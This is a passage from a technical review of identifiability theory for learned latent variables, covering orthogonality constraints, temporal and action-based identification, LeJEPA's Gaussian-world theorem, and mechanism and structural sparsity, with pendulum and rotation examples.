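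Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, credits Rolinek and colleagues (2019) and Kumar and Poole (2020) with tracing disentanglement to the diagonal covariance, and describes the relationships they used as approximate. Simon and colleagues summarize a formal proof by Reizinger and colleagues (2022), in which the diagonal noise makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian perpendicular. When the noise is small, the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become perpendicular too.

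The training loss encourages this but does not guarantee identifiability. This pressure competes with reconstruction quality, and it leaves the usual ambiguity when two latents affect the pixels equally strongly and at right angles. Rotating them by 45 degrees keeps JᵀJ diagonal, so the noise does not favor the original orientation. Autoencoders that add no noise to their codes lack this pressure, and so do JEPAs, which have no decoder. Simon and colleagues also tested the explanation by replacing the diagonal noise with a more flexible kind.

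### Finding the axes after training

Leemann and colleagues consider a trained encoder whose latents are linear mixtures of the true factors z, and ask when orthogonality can be used to separate them. The encoder's output is e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. The task is to find a matrix M such that Me recovers z up to order and scale.

Their theorem assumes that the true mixing has an orthogonal Jacobian and that the encoder is "faithful". A faithful encoder preserves the factors up to the matrix D and does not respond to changes in the image that the factors could not have caused. Under these assumptions, the gradients of the true factors with respect to the pixels are perpendicular, so one can search for an M that makes the new latents' gradients perpendicular.

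Perpendicular gradients at a single image do not identify the factors, because the gradients of any solution can be scaled to the same length and rotated, and they remain perpendicular. Leemann and colleagues therefore require perpendicular gradients at two images, and the ratio of the squared gradient lengths between the images must differ from one factor to the next. This is the PCA condition in another form. Scaling the gradients to equal length at the first image leaves a rotation undetermined, and the lengths at the second image then serve as the variances, which identify the axes only if they are unequal.

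The paper illustrates the failure with a picture of the sky. Two factors might control its left and right halves. If both always affect their pixels in the same way, factors for the upper and lower halves would satisfy the orthogonality condition equally well. The theorem likewise cannot separate the halfway angle and velocity of the two-frame pendulum, because the lengths of their effects have the same ratio in every pair of frames.

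Unlike the results of Simon and colleagues, this theorem makes no assumption about how the factors are distributed, so they may be Gaussian or strongly dependent. It needs no such assumption because it considers only linear changes of the latents, which excludes curved alternatives such as (v, w) on the ball's field. Given a candidate M, a user can also check the condition on gradient lengths directly. Faithfulness is harder to check without knowing the true factors, and it includes linear identifiability, which must be established separately. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly satisfy their requirements. They also give a stronger condition, under which each factor affects a separate set of pixels. This condition needs only one image and no condition on lengths, but the pendulum's angle and velocity violate it because both affect the pixels showing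 the arm.

### Whether orthogonal models can fit the data

All these guarantees assume that an orthogonal model can match the data exactly. Galperin and Köthe conjecture, without proof, that this is often impossible. Specifically, they conjecture that orthogonal maps with separable priors (independent latents) are not universal approximators, so they cannot approximate some distributions, however large the network.

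The problem does not arise for linear models with Gaussian latents, because perpendicular columns of suitable lengths can produce any covariance matrix. Galperin and Köthe prove that their training objective yields the PCA solution in this case. For nonlinear models, a rough count of the free functions supports the conjecture. When there are as many latents as observed variables, a classical description of orthogonal coordinates in n dimensions uses n(n − 1)/2 freely chosen functions of two variables each, and the independent latents add functions of one variable. A general density is a function of n variables, and when n ≥ 3, functions of fewer variables cannot reproduce all such densities.

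Galperin and Köthe therefore add the IMA contrast to the training loss as a penalty with an adjustable weight, instead of requiring exact orthogonality. A larger weight makes the latent variables' effects closer to perpendicular but worsens the fit. The resulting model usually has a small positive contrast, so theorems that assume exact orthogonality do not apply to it directly.

Allowing dependent latents removes the obstacle to fitting, but Simon and colleagues show that a model can then meet the orthogonality condition without separating anything. In their example, the mixing function is the identity, so each latent is an observed variable. The Jacobian is orthogonal, and a sufficiently flexible latent distribution can fit any data perfectly.

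## What proofs say about time and actions

The order of frames can help identify latent variables. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussians at every moment, but z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one step earlier and z₂ a correlation of only 0.5. If the frames are shuffled, these latents are indistinguishable from their 45-degree blends, ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. In the original order, the covariance between ẑ₁ in one frame and ẑ₂ in the frame before is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, while the same covariance between z₁ and z₂ is zero. A model whose latents must evolve independently therefore cannot use the blends.

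If both correlations were 0.9, this covariance would be zero for the blends too, and the order of the frames would not help separate the latents. PCA fails in the same way when two variances are equal. A theorem about dynamical models must therefore assume some further difference between such latents or leave them mixed.

### Early results

Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced two methods that use the time structure of data. In time-contrastive learning (2016), a network learns to identify which segment of a recording each data point came from. This suits latents whose statistics change over time, such as speakers who grow louder and quieter. An ideal classifier has to compute how the log density differs between segments. For independent latents, that difference is a sum of one term per latent, and rotated latents generally cannot reproduce such a sum. In permutation-contrastive learning (2017),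 the network learns to distinguish real pairs of successive observations from pairs in shuffled order. This suits latents whose statistics are constant but whose values depend on their past values.

Both methods assume that the latents do not affect each other. Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Latent State Transitions in Non-Linear Dynamical Systems*, call this assumption unrealistic for a dynamical system, where the next state usually depends on several components of the current one. The pendulum's next angle, for example, depends on both its current angle and its velocity.

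Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) relied on sparse changes instead. If an object moves sideways but not upwards, only one of the two true latents changes, whereas both coordinates would change if the axes were rotated by 45 degrees. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper on state transitions, credits this approach with recovering the latents up to trivial transformations, but lists it among the methods that assume latents do not affect each other.

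### Recovering the transition as well as the state

Forecasting also requires the transition function, and two ICLR 2025 papers give conditions for recovering it along with the latent states.

Hızlı and colleagues write the transition as zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, sₜ), where sₜ is process noise, meaning the random influences on each step. Their example is a cart that balances a pole in the wind. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the noise is the strength and direction of the wind. An auxiliary variable u determines the distribution of the noise. It can be a label for the conditions under which someone made the recording, or the previous value of the noise if the wind changes gradually. The assumptions are:

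- Different states always give different observations.
- Each latent has its own noise variable, and from a given state, different noise always leads to a different next state.
- Given u, the noise variables are independent of each other.
- Changes in u alter the distributions of the latents and of the noise in sufficiently varied ways.

The last assumption concerns how fast the slope and curvature of each latent's log density change with u. With K latents, these rates form a list of 2K numbers for each value of u. The theorem requires 2K values of u whose lists are linearly independent, so the cart and pole, with four latents, need eight values. The same must hold for the noise. The assumption fails if the wind is the same in every recording. It also excludes rotation-invariant Gaussians, which cause the 45-degree problem.

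Variation in the latents is enough to identify them component-wise, which extends a result by Yao and colleagues (2021). But the transition function f turns 2K numbers (state and noise) into K, so several choices of f can produce the same sequence of states. The additional variation in the noise identifies each noise variable component-wise, so the learned transition matches the true one, except that its inputs and outputs are reordered and in unknown units. Non-parametric models in the earlier work estimated only the inverse of the transition, which computes the noise from two successive states and so cannot generate a forecast.

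A pendulum fits these assumptions badly. In the frictionless model from the first section, the current angle and velocity determine the next angle, so the angle has no noise variable. A gust of wind would disturb both the angle and the velocity within a time step, but the disturbances would have the same cause and so would not be independent.

González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Performs Non-Linear System Identification*, need less variation but recover less. Their model encodes the current observation, predicts the next latent state with a learned dynamics model, and has to pick the real next observation out of a set that also contains random ones. It does so by the squared distance between the predicted state and each candidate's encoding. The true process is zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ) + ε, where f is invertible, different states give different observations,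 and ε is Gaussian noise with the same distribution at every step. At the optimum, with unlimited data, the learned latents are

ẑ = Lz + b,

where b is a constant and L is an invertible matrix. L rescales the latents so that the noise is equally strong in every direction, and then applies an unknown orthogonal matrix.

The proof relies on Gaussian noise, which makes the log probability of a next state depend on its squared distance from the predicted state. The model's distances have to match the true ones, so its latent space can be a rotated version of the true space but not a curved distortion of it, which would change some distances.

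If the learned latents are ẑ = Lz + b, the learned transition is f̂(ẑ) = L f(L⁻¹(ẑ − b)) + b, which unmixes the latents, applies the true transition f and mixes the result again. If f is linear with matrix A, the learned matrix is LAL⁻¹, apart from the offset. It has the same eigenvalues as A, but the latents may still be mixed, as with linear identifiability in general.

This theorem doesn't require several noise conditions or independent noise variables, so it allows gusts that disturb angle and velocity together. It does require some noise in every direction, as well as a dynamics model. González Laiz and colleagues show that contrastive training that only treats successive states as similar cannot identify the dynamics, even for a linear system, because it effectively assumes that A is the identity matrix.

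### The Gaussian world of LeJEPA

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study LeJEPA, a method with no decoder and, in its basic form, no dynamics model. It trains an encoder to give successive frames similar latents. An encoder with the same output for every frame would do this perfectly, so LeJEPA adds a second term that pushes the distribution of the latents towards a standard Gaussian. The theorem assumes that the model has as many latents as the world, and that the encoder minimizes the alignment loss, the average of ‖ẑ′ − ẑ‖², among all encoders whose latents are standard Gaussian.

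The world in the theorem has independent standard Gaussian latents that change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where z′ is the next state, η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each latent keeps a fraction ρ of its value and gains some noise. Its variance after the step is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1, so the distribution never changes.

Because each learned latent has variance 1, its share of the loss is 2 minus twice the correlation between its successive values. The loss is therefore lowest for the encoder whose outputs are most positively correlated from one step to the next.

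To find it, Klindt and colleagues split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using Hermite polynomials. These are polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when their inputs are Gaussian. The first three for a single latent are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The quadratic one shows what a step of the dynamics does. Given the current z, the expected value of z′² − 1 is

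ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the step returns the same polynomial, multiplied by ρ². For a polynomial of degree d, the factor is ρᵈ. The table gives the values for ρ = 0.9, with each polynomial scaled to variance 1.

| Output of the encoder | Degree | Correlation with its next value | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.542 |

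Parts of different degree are also uncorrelated across time steps, so the correlation of a mixed output is the average of its parts' correlations, weighted by their shares of the variance. An output with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. Any curvature lowers the correlation below the maximum of 0.9 that a purely linear output reaches.

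So each optimal output is a weighted sum of the true latents. Because each output has variance 1, its weights form a vector of unit length, and because the outputs are uncorrelated, these vectors are perpendicular. The encoder therefore returns ẑ = Qz, where Q is an orthogonal matrix. Klindt and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some classical results about Hermite polynomials.

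This argument hardly depends on the mixing function, which can be highly nonlinear as long as the encoder can undo it. But the Gaussian constraint would not be enough without the alignment loss. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a spiral map that rotates each point of the plane around the origin by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the origin. This map scrambles the latents while preserving a standard Gaussian. The alignment loss rules it out because the scrambled latents are nonlinear functions of the true ones and so have a higher loss.

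### Orthogonality as the remaining ambiguity

Training leaves the orthogonal matrix in this theorem undetermined. A 45-degree blend of two latents is linear, so at ρ = 0.9 it has a correlation of exactly 0.9 with its next value, just like the true latents. The blends also follow the same transition, ẑ′ = ρẑ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − ρ². Neither the loss nor the learned dynamics shows where the true axes lie. *DSReg* (2026) is motivated by the same gap between recovering latents up to a rotation and recovering them individually, and aims to close it without reconstruction.

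The theorem involves two of the four meanings of "orthogonal". Its proof assumes that the learned latents are uncorrelated with unit variance, but does not use the rest of the Gaussian constraint on them. The result still contains an unknown orthogonal matrix. A user who makes the latents uncorrelated and then takes this matrix as a sign of disentanglement has misunderstood the guarantee.

Different speeds could in principle reveal the axes, as in the opening example, but this loss doesn't distinguish the latents from blends of them. If two latents have correlations of 0.9 and 0.85, each 45-degree blend has a correlation of 0.875, so the total is 1.75 for both the latents and the blends. A larger difference in speed can cause a latent to be lost. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.7, the square of the slow latent has a correlation of 0.81, higher than the fast latent's 0.7. If the outputs only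 have to be uncorrelated with unit variance, the best two are then the slow latent and its square, and the fast latent is left out. To avoid this, the fastest latent must change less than twice as fast as the slowest, which means that the smallest correlation must exceed the square of the largest.

An older method does use the latents' speeds. Klindt and colleagues describe an algorithm by Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) based on slow feature analysis, which searches for the most slowly varying functions of the data. The algorithm finds the slowest latent, removes everything that is a function of it, and repeats the search. If all the speeds differ, this identifies each latent up to an increasing or decreasing function, even if the latents aren't Gaussian. But errors accumulate from round to round, and Klindt and colleagues put the practical limit at about six latents.

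The independence assumption also matters, because it rules out rotation between latents in the Gaussian world. Consider a lightly damped pendulum with small swings and random pushes, in units that give angle and velocity equal variance. Suppose that between frames the state shrinks by a factor of 0.99 and turns by 10 degrees in the plane of angle and velocity. The angle's correlation with its next value is 0.99 × cos 10°, or about 0.975. The energy changes only through damping and noise, so its correlation is 0.99², or about 0.980. An encoder with uncorrelated outputs would score better by encoding the energy than the angle, although the energy does not determine the arm's position. A model that predicts the motion, like that of González Laiz and colleagues, does not favor slow quantities in this way, because it can learn the rotation.

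### Why only Gaussian latents allow linear recovery

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds in which the latents are independent, their distribution does not change over time, and each step adds noise that does not depend on the current state. In such a world, if every optimal encoder with uncorrelated outputs of unit variance is linear, then the latents must be Gaussian.

The proof treats the transition as a continuous random motion with constant noise strength K. Let p be the density of one latent. A function φ of that latent has an expected rate of change of

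Kφ″ + K(log p)′φ′.

The slowly varying functions are those for which this rate equals −λφ with a small λ, so they decay slowly towards their average. Linear recovery requires the slowest one to be the latent z itself. If φ = z and z has mean zero, then φ′ = 1 and φ″ = 0, which leaves K(log p)′ = −λz. Integrating gives log p = −λz²/(2K) plus a constant, so p must be Gaussian.

A particle that wanders between walls at 0 and 1, and is equally likely to be anywhere between them, shows what happens otherwise. Here log p is constant and the slowest function is cos(πz). This function decreases all the way from one wall to the other, so it preserves the order of positions, but it is almost flat near the walls. An encoder trained to find the slowest function would return cos(πz), a distorted version of the position. The formal proof covers latents that can take any real value, not a bounded range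 like this one, but the mechanism is the same.

In general, the slowest function of a single latent is monotonic. Klindt and colleagues sketch an argument that when several latents share the same distribution and dynamics, the encoder applies the same nonlinear function to each latent and then rotates the result. They leave a rigorous treatment for later work.

They describe their theory as the reverse of classical ICA, in which Gaussian latents are the one case where separation fails. Their theorem makes the recovery linear when the latents are Gaussian, but it doesn't separate them either, because the rotational symmetry that defeats ICA still leaves the axes undetermined. With other distributions, the latents would be distorted nonlinearly but would remain independent and non-Gaussian. Linear ICA could then remove the rotation and separate them, though without restoring their linear scale,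 provided that training had required only uncorrelated outputs and had not forced them to be Gaussian.

Klindt and colleagues summarize the two theorems as an "if and only if", but this holds only with the right transition. Their appendix gives a counterexample with Gaussian latents in which every value between −1 and 1 changes sign at each step, before the usual shrinking and noise. The latents stay Gaussian and the noise stays additive, but linear outputs are no longer guaranteed to be the most predictable. Such jumps are impossible if the latents move continuously with constant noise strength, and in that case Gaussian latents do imply the right transition.

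### Planning with rotated latents

For some purposes the unknown rotation does not matter. A planner chooses a sequence of actions that minimizes the total expected cost, which consists of a cost ℓ(z, a) for each step and a cost for the final state. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with ẑ = Qz gives the same actions and the same total cost as planning with z if rotating the state never changes any cost:

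ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every orthogonal matrix R,

and likewise for the final cost. The proof is short. Any sequence of actions leads to the same trajectory in both descriptions, apart from the rotation, and the rotation does not affect the cost. The best sequence is therefore the same.

The condition holds for a cost function that depends only on the length of the state vector. It also holds for a cost function for reaching a goal, if the goal rotates with the state. Supplying the goal as an image ensures this, because the encoder applies the same rotation to the goal and the current state, so the distance between their encodings equals the distance between the true states.

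Costs that single out one latent do not qualify. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the pendulum's angle small and penalizes ẑ₁², believing that ẑ₁ is the angle. If the model has learned the 45-degree blends, the penalty is half the square of angle plus velocity. This is zero whenever the velocity is equal and opposite to the angle, so the arm can be far from vertical without penalty as long as it is moving back at the matching speed. Klindt and colleagues list quadratic costs in the learned coordinates as an application of their theorem. The planner solves such a problem correctly, but the problem corresponds to a different cost in the true coordinates. To get the intended cost, the engineer has to rotate the cost matrix W into QWQᵀ, which requires knowing Q.

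The planning theorem also assumes that the planner knows how actions change the state. Klindt and colleagues prove nothing about learning this from data. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) shows that, for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, predicting the next latent state from the current one and the action can identify both the latents, up to an orthogonal matrix, and the average effect of each action. This result depends on two conditions. The first separates the predictable parts of the signal from the rest, and the second requires the actions to vary enough when the state is held fixed.

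A pendulum with a motor shows why the actions have to vary. If the controller that produced the data always pushed against the motion with a force proportional to the velocity, the motor's effect would look exactly like friction. A model could predict this data perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when the motor pushes the other way. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* finds a milder form of this problem when the actions vary only weakly, where predictions are accurate under the original controller but much less accurate for other actions.

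### How actions can fix the axes

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that actions can remove the mixture entirely and identify the latents component-wise, again without a decoder. The latents may influence each other from one step to the next, but their next values must be independent of each other given the current state and the action. The learned transition has the same structure, with a separate distribution for each learned latent and the product of these as the probability of the next state. Training rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and, to prevent collapse, high entropy (a wide spread of latent values).

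The main assumption concerns how actions change the transition. For a given current state and action, the log density of each latent's next value has a slope and a curvature, so d latents give a list of 2d numbers per action. There must be 2d + 1 actions for which subtracting one baseline action's list from each of the others gives 2d linearly independent lists. Three latents therefore require seven actions, and the six lists of differences form a 6 × 6 matrix that must be invertible.

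The proof shows where the number 2d comes from.

1. At the optimum, the learned latents retain all the information that the true ones have about the transition. Liu and colleagues use this to show that the true latents are locally a smooth function T of the learned ones.
2. Changing from one action to another changes the log probability of the next state by the same amount in both descriptions. The factor that accounts for the change of coordinates does not depend on the action, so it cancels.
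3. In the learned description, this change is a sum of one term per learned latent. Its mixed derivative with respect to two different learned latents, ẑⱼ and ẑₖ, is therefore zero.
4. Writing the same derivative in terms of the true latents gives one linear equation for each action other than the baseline. The unknowns are the d mixed second derivatives of T and the d products (∂Tᵢ/∂ẑⱼ)(∂Tᵢ/∂ẑₖ), one for each true latent i.
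5. There are 2d equations and 2d unknowns. Since the matrix of differences is invertible, every unknown must be zero.
6. If the products are all zero, no true latent can respond to two learned latents at once. Each therefore depends on exactly one, and continuity keeps the matching the same everywhere.

These equations depend only on differences between actions. An action that produces the same transition as the baseline adds a column of zeros to the matrix, and two actions with the same effect add identical columns. In either case, the matrix is not invertible. Seven buttons on a controller are therefore not enough for three latents if two do the same thing. If no action has an effect, the equations don't constrain the latents, and a mixture of the latents can fit the data as well as the true ones.

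Even many different actions may not satisfy the assumption. Suppose the next value of each latent is Gaussian, with a mean and variance that can depend on the action. The slope of the log density at z is −(z − mean)/variance, and its curvature is −1/variance. If actions change only the means, the curvature never changes, and half the rows of the matrix are zero. If actions change only the variances, each latent's slope difference is a fixed multiple of its curvature difference, so the rows are not linearly independent. The assumption can therefore hold only if actions change both means and variances.

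Suppose two latents, z₁ and z₂, have independent noise of variance 1. If actions only push the state in various directions, a model with rotated latents can rotate the pushes too and fit the data perfectly. Now suppose that one action raises the noise variance of z₁ to 3 and leaves that of z₂ at 1. Under this action, the noise in the 45-degree blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 has a covariance of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A model that must treat the noise in its latents as independent cannot reproduce this covariance, so it cannot use the blends as its latents. In linear Gaussian dynamics, an action ordinarily shifts only the mean, so action-conditioned prediction can leave a rotation undetermined.

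The motor on the pendulum is such an action. Different torques shift the velocity by different amounts but do not normally change the random disturbances, so the assumption fails however many torques the data contain. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for one of the simplest controlled systems. The angle and velocity may still be identifiable, because the assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary.

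The theorem adds a further restriction by giving the entropy term a weight λ greater than 1. Each learned latent lies between 0 and 1, and the proof relies on an encoder that reaches the lowest conceivable training loss. With λ above 1, this requires the learned latents to be spread evenly over the whole cube, which makes them independent of each other within each frame. If each learned latent is a function of one true latent, the true latents must also be independent within each frame. Latents that influence each other over time usually are not, and in that case no encoder reaches that loss. The rest of the argument does not use the even spread, so setting λ to exactly 1 appears to avoid the problem.

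## What proofs say about sparsity

Blending two latents usually creates connections that neither latent had alone. If z₁ affects one part of an image and z₂ affects another, a blend of the two affects both parts. A modeller who picks the model with the fewest connections can therefore often exclude blends that an orthogonality constraint would allow. The literature uses the word "sparse" for three different things:

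- *Sparse latent values.* Most latents are zero in any given frame. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for interpretable features inside language models, rely on this.
- *A sparse transition graph.* The next value of each latent depends on only a few current latents or actions.
- *A sparse mixing Jacobian.* Each latent affects only some of the observed variables, so many partial derivatives are always zero.

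A model can have one kind of sparsity without the others. The position of a ball is almost never zero, for example, but it may affect only a small part of the image. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a penalty on latent values with a penalty on the Jacobian, using three image-generating methods and three image datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, the Jacobian penalty had a higher average score for how much each latent concentrates on one factor. Several of the differences were smaller than the variation between the three training runs, so the evidence is modest. Most identifiability theorems for dynamical models concern the transition graph or the Jacobian.

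### Mechanism sparsity

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2021) proposed learning the latents together with a graph of what affects them, and penalizing the number of edges. Its example is a scene with a tree, a ball and a remote-controlled robot, where the latents are the three horizontal positions. The tree's position depends only on its own past. The robot's position depends on its own past, the remote control and, when they collide, the tree. The ball's position depends on its own past and on the tree and the robot, since it can bounce off both. This graph has seven edges. If a model replaced the positions of the tree and the ball with two blends of them, each blend and the robot's position would depend on the past values of all three latents. With the edge from the remote control, the graph would have ten edges.

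Fewer edges do not always mean better latents. Suppose an action a pushes z₁, and the two latents influence each other:

z₁′ = 0.7z₁ + 0.2z₂ + a + noise, and z₂′ = 0.2z₁ + 0.7z₂ + noise,

where the noise terms are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The 45-degree blends (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 don't influence each other. Each keeps a fixed fraction of its own value, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, and the action pushes both. The true latents have five edges and the blends have four, so a penalty on edges would select the blends. A longer paper by Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, uses a general example of this kind to show that independent noise does not identify the latents or their graph.

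The 2021 theorem adds conditions that exclude such cases. For Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the argument has four steps.

1. The expected next state must vary in every direction as the past state and action change. The learned latents are then an invertible linear mixture of the true ones.
2. The influence of each latent and action must also vary. For the latents, take the matrix of partial derivatives of the expected next state with respect to the current one. As the state changes, these matrices must span every pattern of strengths that the graph allows. The learned graph then contains all the true edges, up to the order of the latents.
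3. The learned graph may have no more edges than the true one, so the two graphs must match.
4. A condition on the true graph, the graphical criterion, then ensures that the mixture only reorders and rescales the latents.

Linear dynamics with one step of memory fail step 2 whenever the transition graph has more than one edge, because the derivatives are the same in every state. So the theorem doesn't cover the two-latent example or a pendulum with small swings.

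The graphical criterion uses three kinds of set: the latents that affect a given latent, the latents that it affects, and the latents that a given action affects. For every latent, the intersection of one or more of these sets must contain only that latent. In the scene, the tree is the only latent that affects the tree, and the ball is the only latent that the ball affects. The robot is the only latent that both affects the robot and is affected by it. Lachapelle and colleagues show that the criterion holds if every latent affects its own next value and no two latents each affect the other. A pendulum's angle and velocity affect each other, and without actions they fail the criterion.

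To learn the graph, the model gives each possible edge an on-off switch with a learned probability, and the training loss includes a penalty on the number of edges. A weak penalty leaves the graph too dense, while one that is too strong removes real edges. The 2024 version replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of edges, which Lachapelle and colleagues found easier to tune.

### What remains mixed when the criterion fails

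*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* drops the graphical criterion and derives which latents can remain mixed for a given graph. It describes the result with an entanglement graph, which links each true latent to the learned latents it depends on. The model is completely disentangled if these links are one-to-one, and partially disentangled if some links are missing but the rest are not one-to-one.

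In a pendulum driven by a motor, for example, the motor directly changes the velocity but not the angle within one time step. Every learned latent that depends on the velocity therefore responds to the motor. If the model may use only one edge from the motor, only one of its two latents can depend on the velocity, and the other must be a function of the angle alone. The latent that depends on the velocity may also depend on the angle, so an action that affects only the velocity isolates only the angle.

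For a pendulum without noise, a sparsity penalty would even favour such a mixture, because it has fewer edges. If the latents are the textbook ones, angle z₁ and velocity z₂, each depends on both, and the motor affects the velocity, which makes five edges. If they are instead the current angle and the next angle, z₁ + z₂Δt, there are four. After one step, the first latent takes the old value of the second, so it has one incoming edge, while the second depends on both latents and the motor, so it has three. The theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues do not cover this case, because they require noise in every latent.

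### Actions with few targets

Actions alone can satisfy the graphical criterion. Suppose there are three latents and three actions. The first action affects z₁ and z₂, the second affects z₁ and z₃, and the third affects z₂ and z₃. Then z₁ is the only latent that the first and second actions both affect, z₂ is the only one that the first and third both affect, and z₃ is the only one that the second and third both affect. So the criterion can hold even when every action affects more than one latent, and nobody needs to know in advance which latents an action affects.

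The theorem of Liu and colleagues in the previous section required seven actions for three latents, and the actions had to change both the means and the variances of the next state. Sparse actions can identify latents by shifting the means alone. If one action pushes z₁ and another pushes z₂, a model with rotated latents needs four edges from actions to latents instead of two.

An action that affects several latents must shift them in varying proportions. Suppose a button always pushes z₁ and z₂ by equal amounts. The push changes (z₁ + z₂)/√2 but not (z₁ − z₂)/√2, so a graph over these two blends needs only one edge from the button, while a graph over the true latents needs two. The proportions can vary if the button's effect depends on the current state.

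Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems*, prove a result for systems without noise. They fix the graph in advance by using the controllable canonical form, a standard form from control engineering. In this form the latents make a chain. The input enters only the last latent, and at each step every other latent takes the value that the next latent in the chain had one step earlier. For an object pushed by a force, the two latents are its current and next positions, each multiplied by the object's mass, much like the successive angles of the pendulum.

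One proof shows that, for linear systems with one input, the learned latents equal the true ones times a common constant, and the learned dynamics have the correct coefficients. It requires that the experimenter can vary the input from any state and that the number of latents is known. Over n steps, a sequence of inputs can move an n-dimensional state in all n directions. The encoder's response to these movements must not depend on the starting state, so the encoder can only return a linear mixture of the latents plus a constant. The chain structure then rules out every mixture except a common rescaling. If the system has no unique resting point, as with a frictionless object, the learned latents may also be shifted by an unknown constant.

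This is a strong guarantee, but it applies to the latents of a form the modeller has chosen. The object's velocity is then the difference between two latents, divided by the mass and the time step.

*CausalWAM* (2026) applies sparsity in the opposite direction. To identify which latents determine an agent's actions, it limits how many latents each component of the action may depend on.

### Sparsity that depends on the current state

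A single graph for all states can be dense even when few connections are active at any moment. For example, two balls affect each other only when they collide, but the overall graph has to include that connection. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that sparsity within particular regions of the state space can identify quantities that sparsity in the overall graph cannot. The theorem concerns the parameters of a system, such as masses, which stay constant within one trajectory but vary between trajectories. It assumes that the state is observed, so it does not directly solve the problem of identifying latent states from video.

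With a single graph, the criterion identifies a parameter if no other parameter affects everything it affects. If the graph depends on the state, the criterion fails only if some other parameter affects everything the first one affects in every region.

Suppose a puck slides across a floor whose left and right halves have different friction coefficients. Both coefficients affect the puck's velocity, so a single dependency graph for the whole floor doesn't separate them. But each coefficient matters only on its own half, so a model that used their sum and difference would need two connections in each half instead of one. If three parameters act only in pairs, with a different pair in each region, no single region isolates a parameter, but the overlap between two pairs does.

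The theorem assumes that trajectories can pass between the regions. If they can't, Baumgartner and colleagues prove separation only within each region. The effects of the true parameters must also vary sufficiently, as in the theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues. To learn the graphs, Baumgartner and colleagues use a transformer whose connections switch on and off with the state, and they penalize the number of paths through it.

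### Structural sparsity

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) applies sparsity to the mixing function. It assumes independent latents and a smooth, invertible mixing function, and selects the model whose mixing function has the fewest nonzero entries in its Jacobian. Its main condition, structural sparsity, is that each latent has a group of observed variables with only that latent in common. Together with some milder conditions, this identifies the latents component-wise without using time, actions or labels. The original theorem requires as many observed variables as latents, and *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends it to data with more, such as images.

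Lighting that affects every pixel violates the condition. If a ball's position affects some group of pixels, the lighting affects all of them too, so no group of pixels can single out the ball.

Zheng and colleagues study what sparsity can still recover in such cases. They group latents by which observed variables the latents affect, and aim to recover each group even if the latents within it remain mixed. The Jacobian need not be very sparse, as long as the latents have different patterns of effects. They also do not assume that the latents are independent. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* lists avoiding this assumption among the main attractions of work on sparse Jacobians.

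However, sparsity can fail to identify the latents when they are not required to be independent. Let x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂, so the Jacobian has three nonzero entries. A model with latents z₁ + z₂ and z₂ also has three, so sparsity cannot distinguish z₁ from z₁ + z₂, even though z₁ and z₂ affect different sets of observed variables. This is a counterexample to part of the main theorem of Zheng and colleagues, under which z₁ should not depend on the second learned latent. A model that uses x₁ and x₂ as its latents has only two nonzero entries, so the sparsity penalty alone would select it. Their theorem excludes that model through a separate assumption about the two Jacobians. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, requiring independent latents excludes both alternatives.

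### DSReg and dependency footprints

*DSReg* combines sparsity with a weaker requirement, that the latents be uncorrelated. It starts from the LeJEPA theorem in the previous section, which states that training in a Gaussian world recovers the latents up to an unknown orthogonal matrix, ẑ = Qz. Q cannot be determined from the distribution of the latents, but rotating the latents changes how the observations depend on each one.

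Let D(z) be the Jacobian of the true mixing function. If a further rotation R gives candidate latents z̃ = Rẑ, then z = QᵀRᵀz̃, and by the chain rule the Jacobian with respect to z̃ is D(z)QᵀRᵀ. An entry of this matrix is active if it is nonzero with positive probability. The method searches for the rotation R that gives the fewest active entries.

Suppose x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂² and x₃ = z₂. Each latent affects two observed variables, so there are four dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each blend of the latents affects all three observed variables, so there are six. Choosing the representation with fewer dependencies therefore selects the true latents over the rotated ones.

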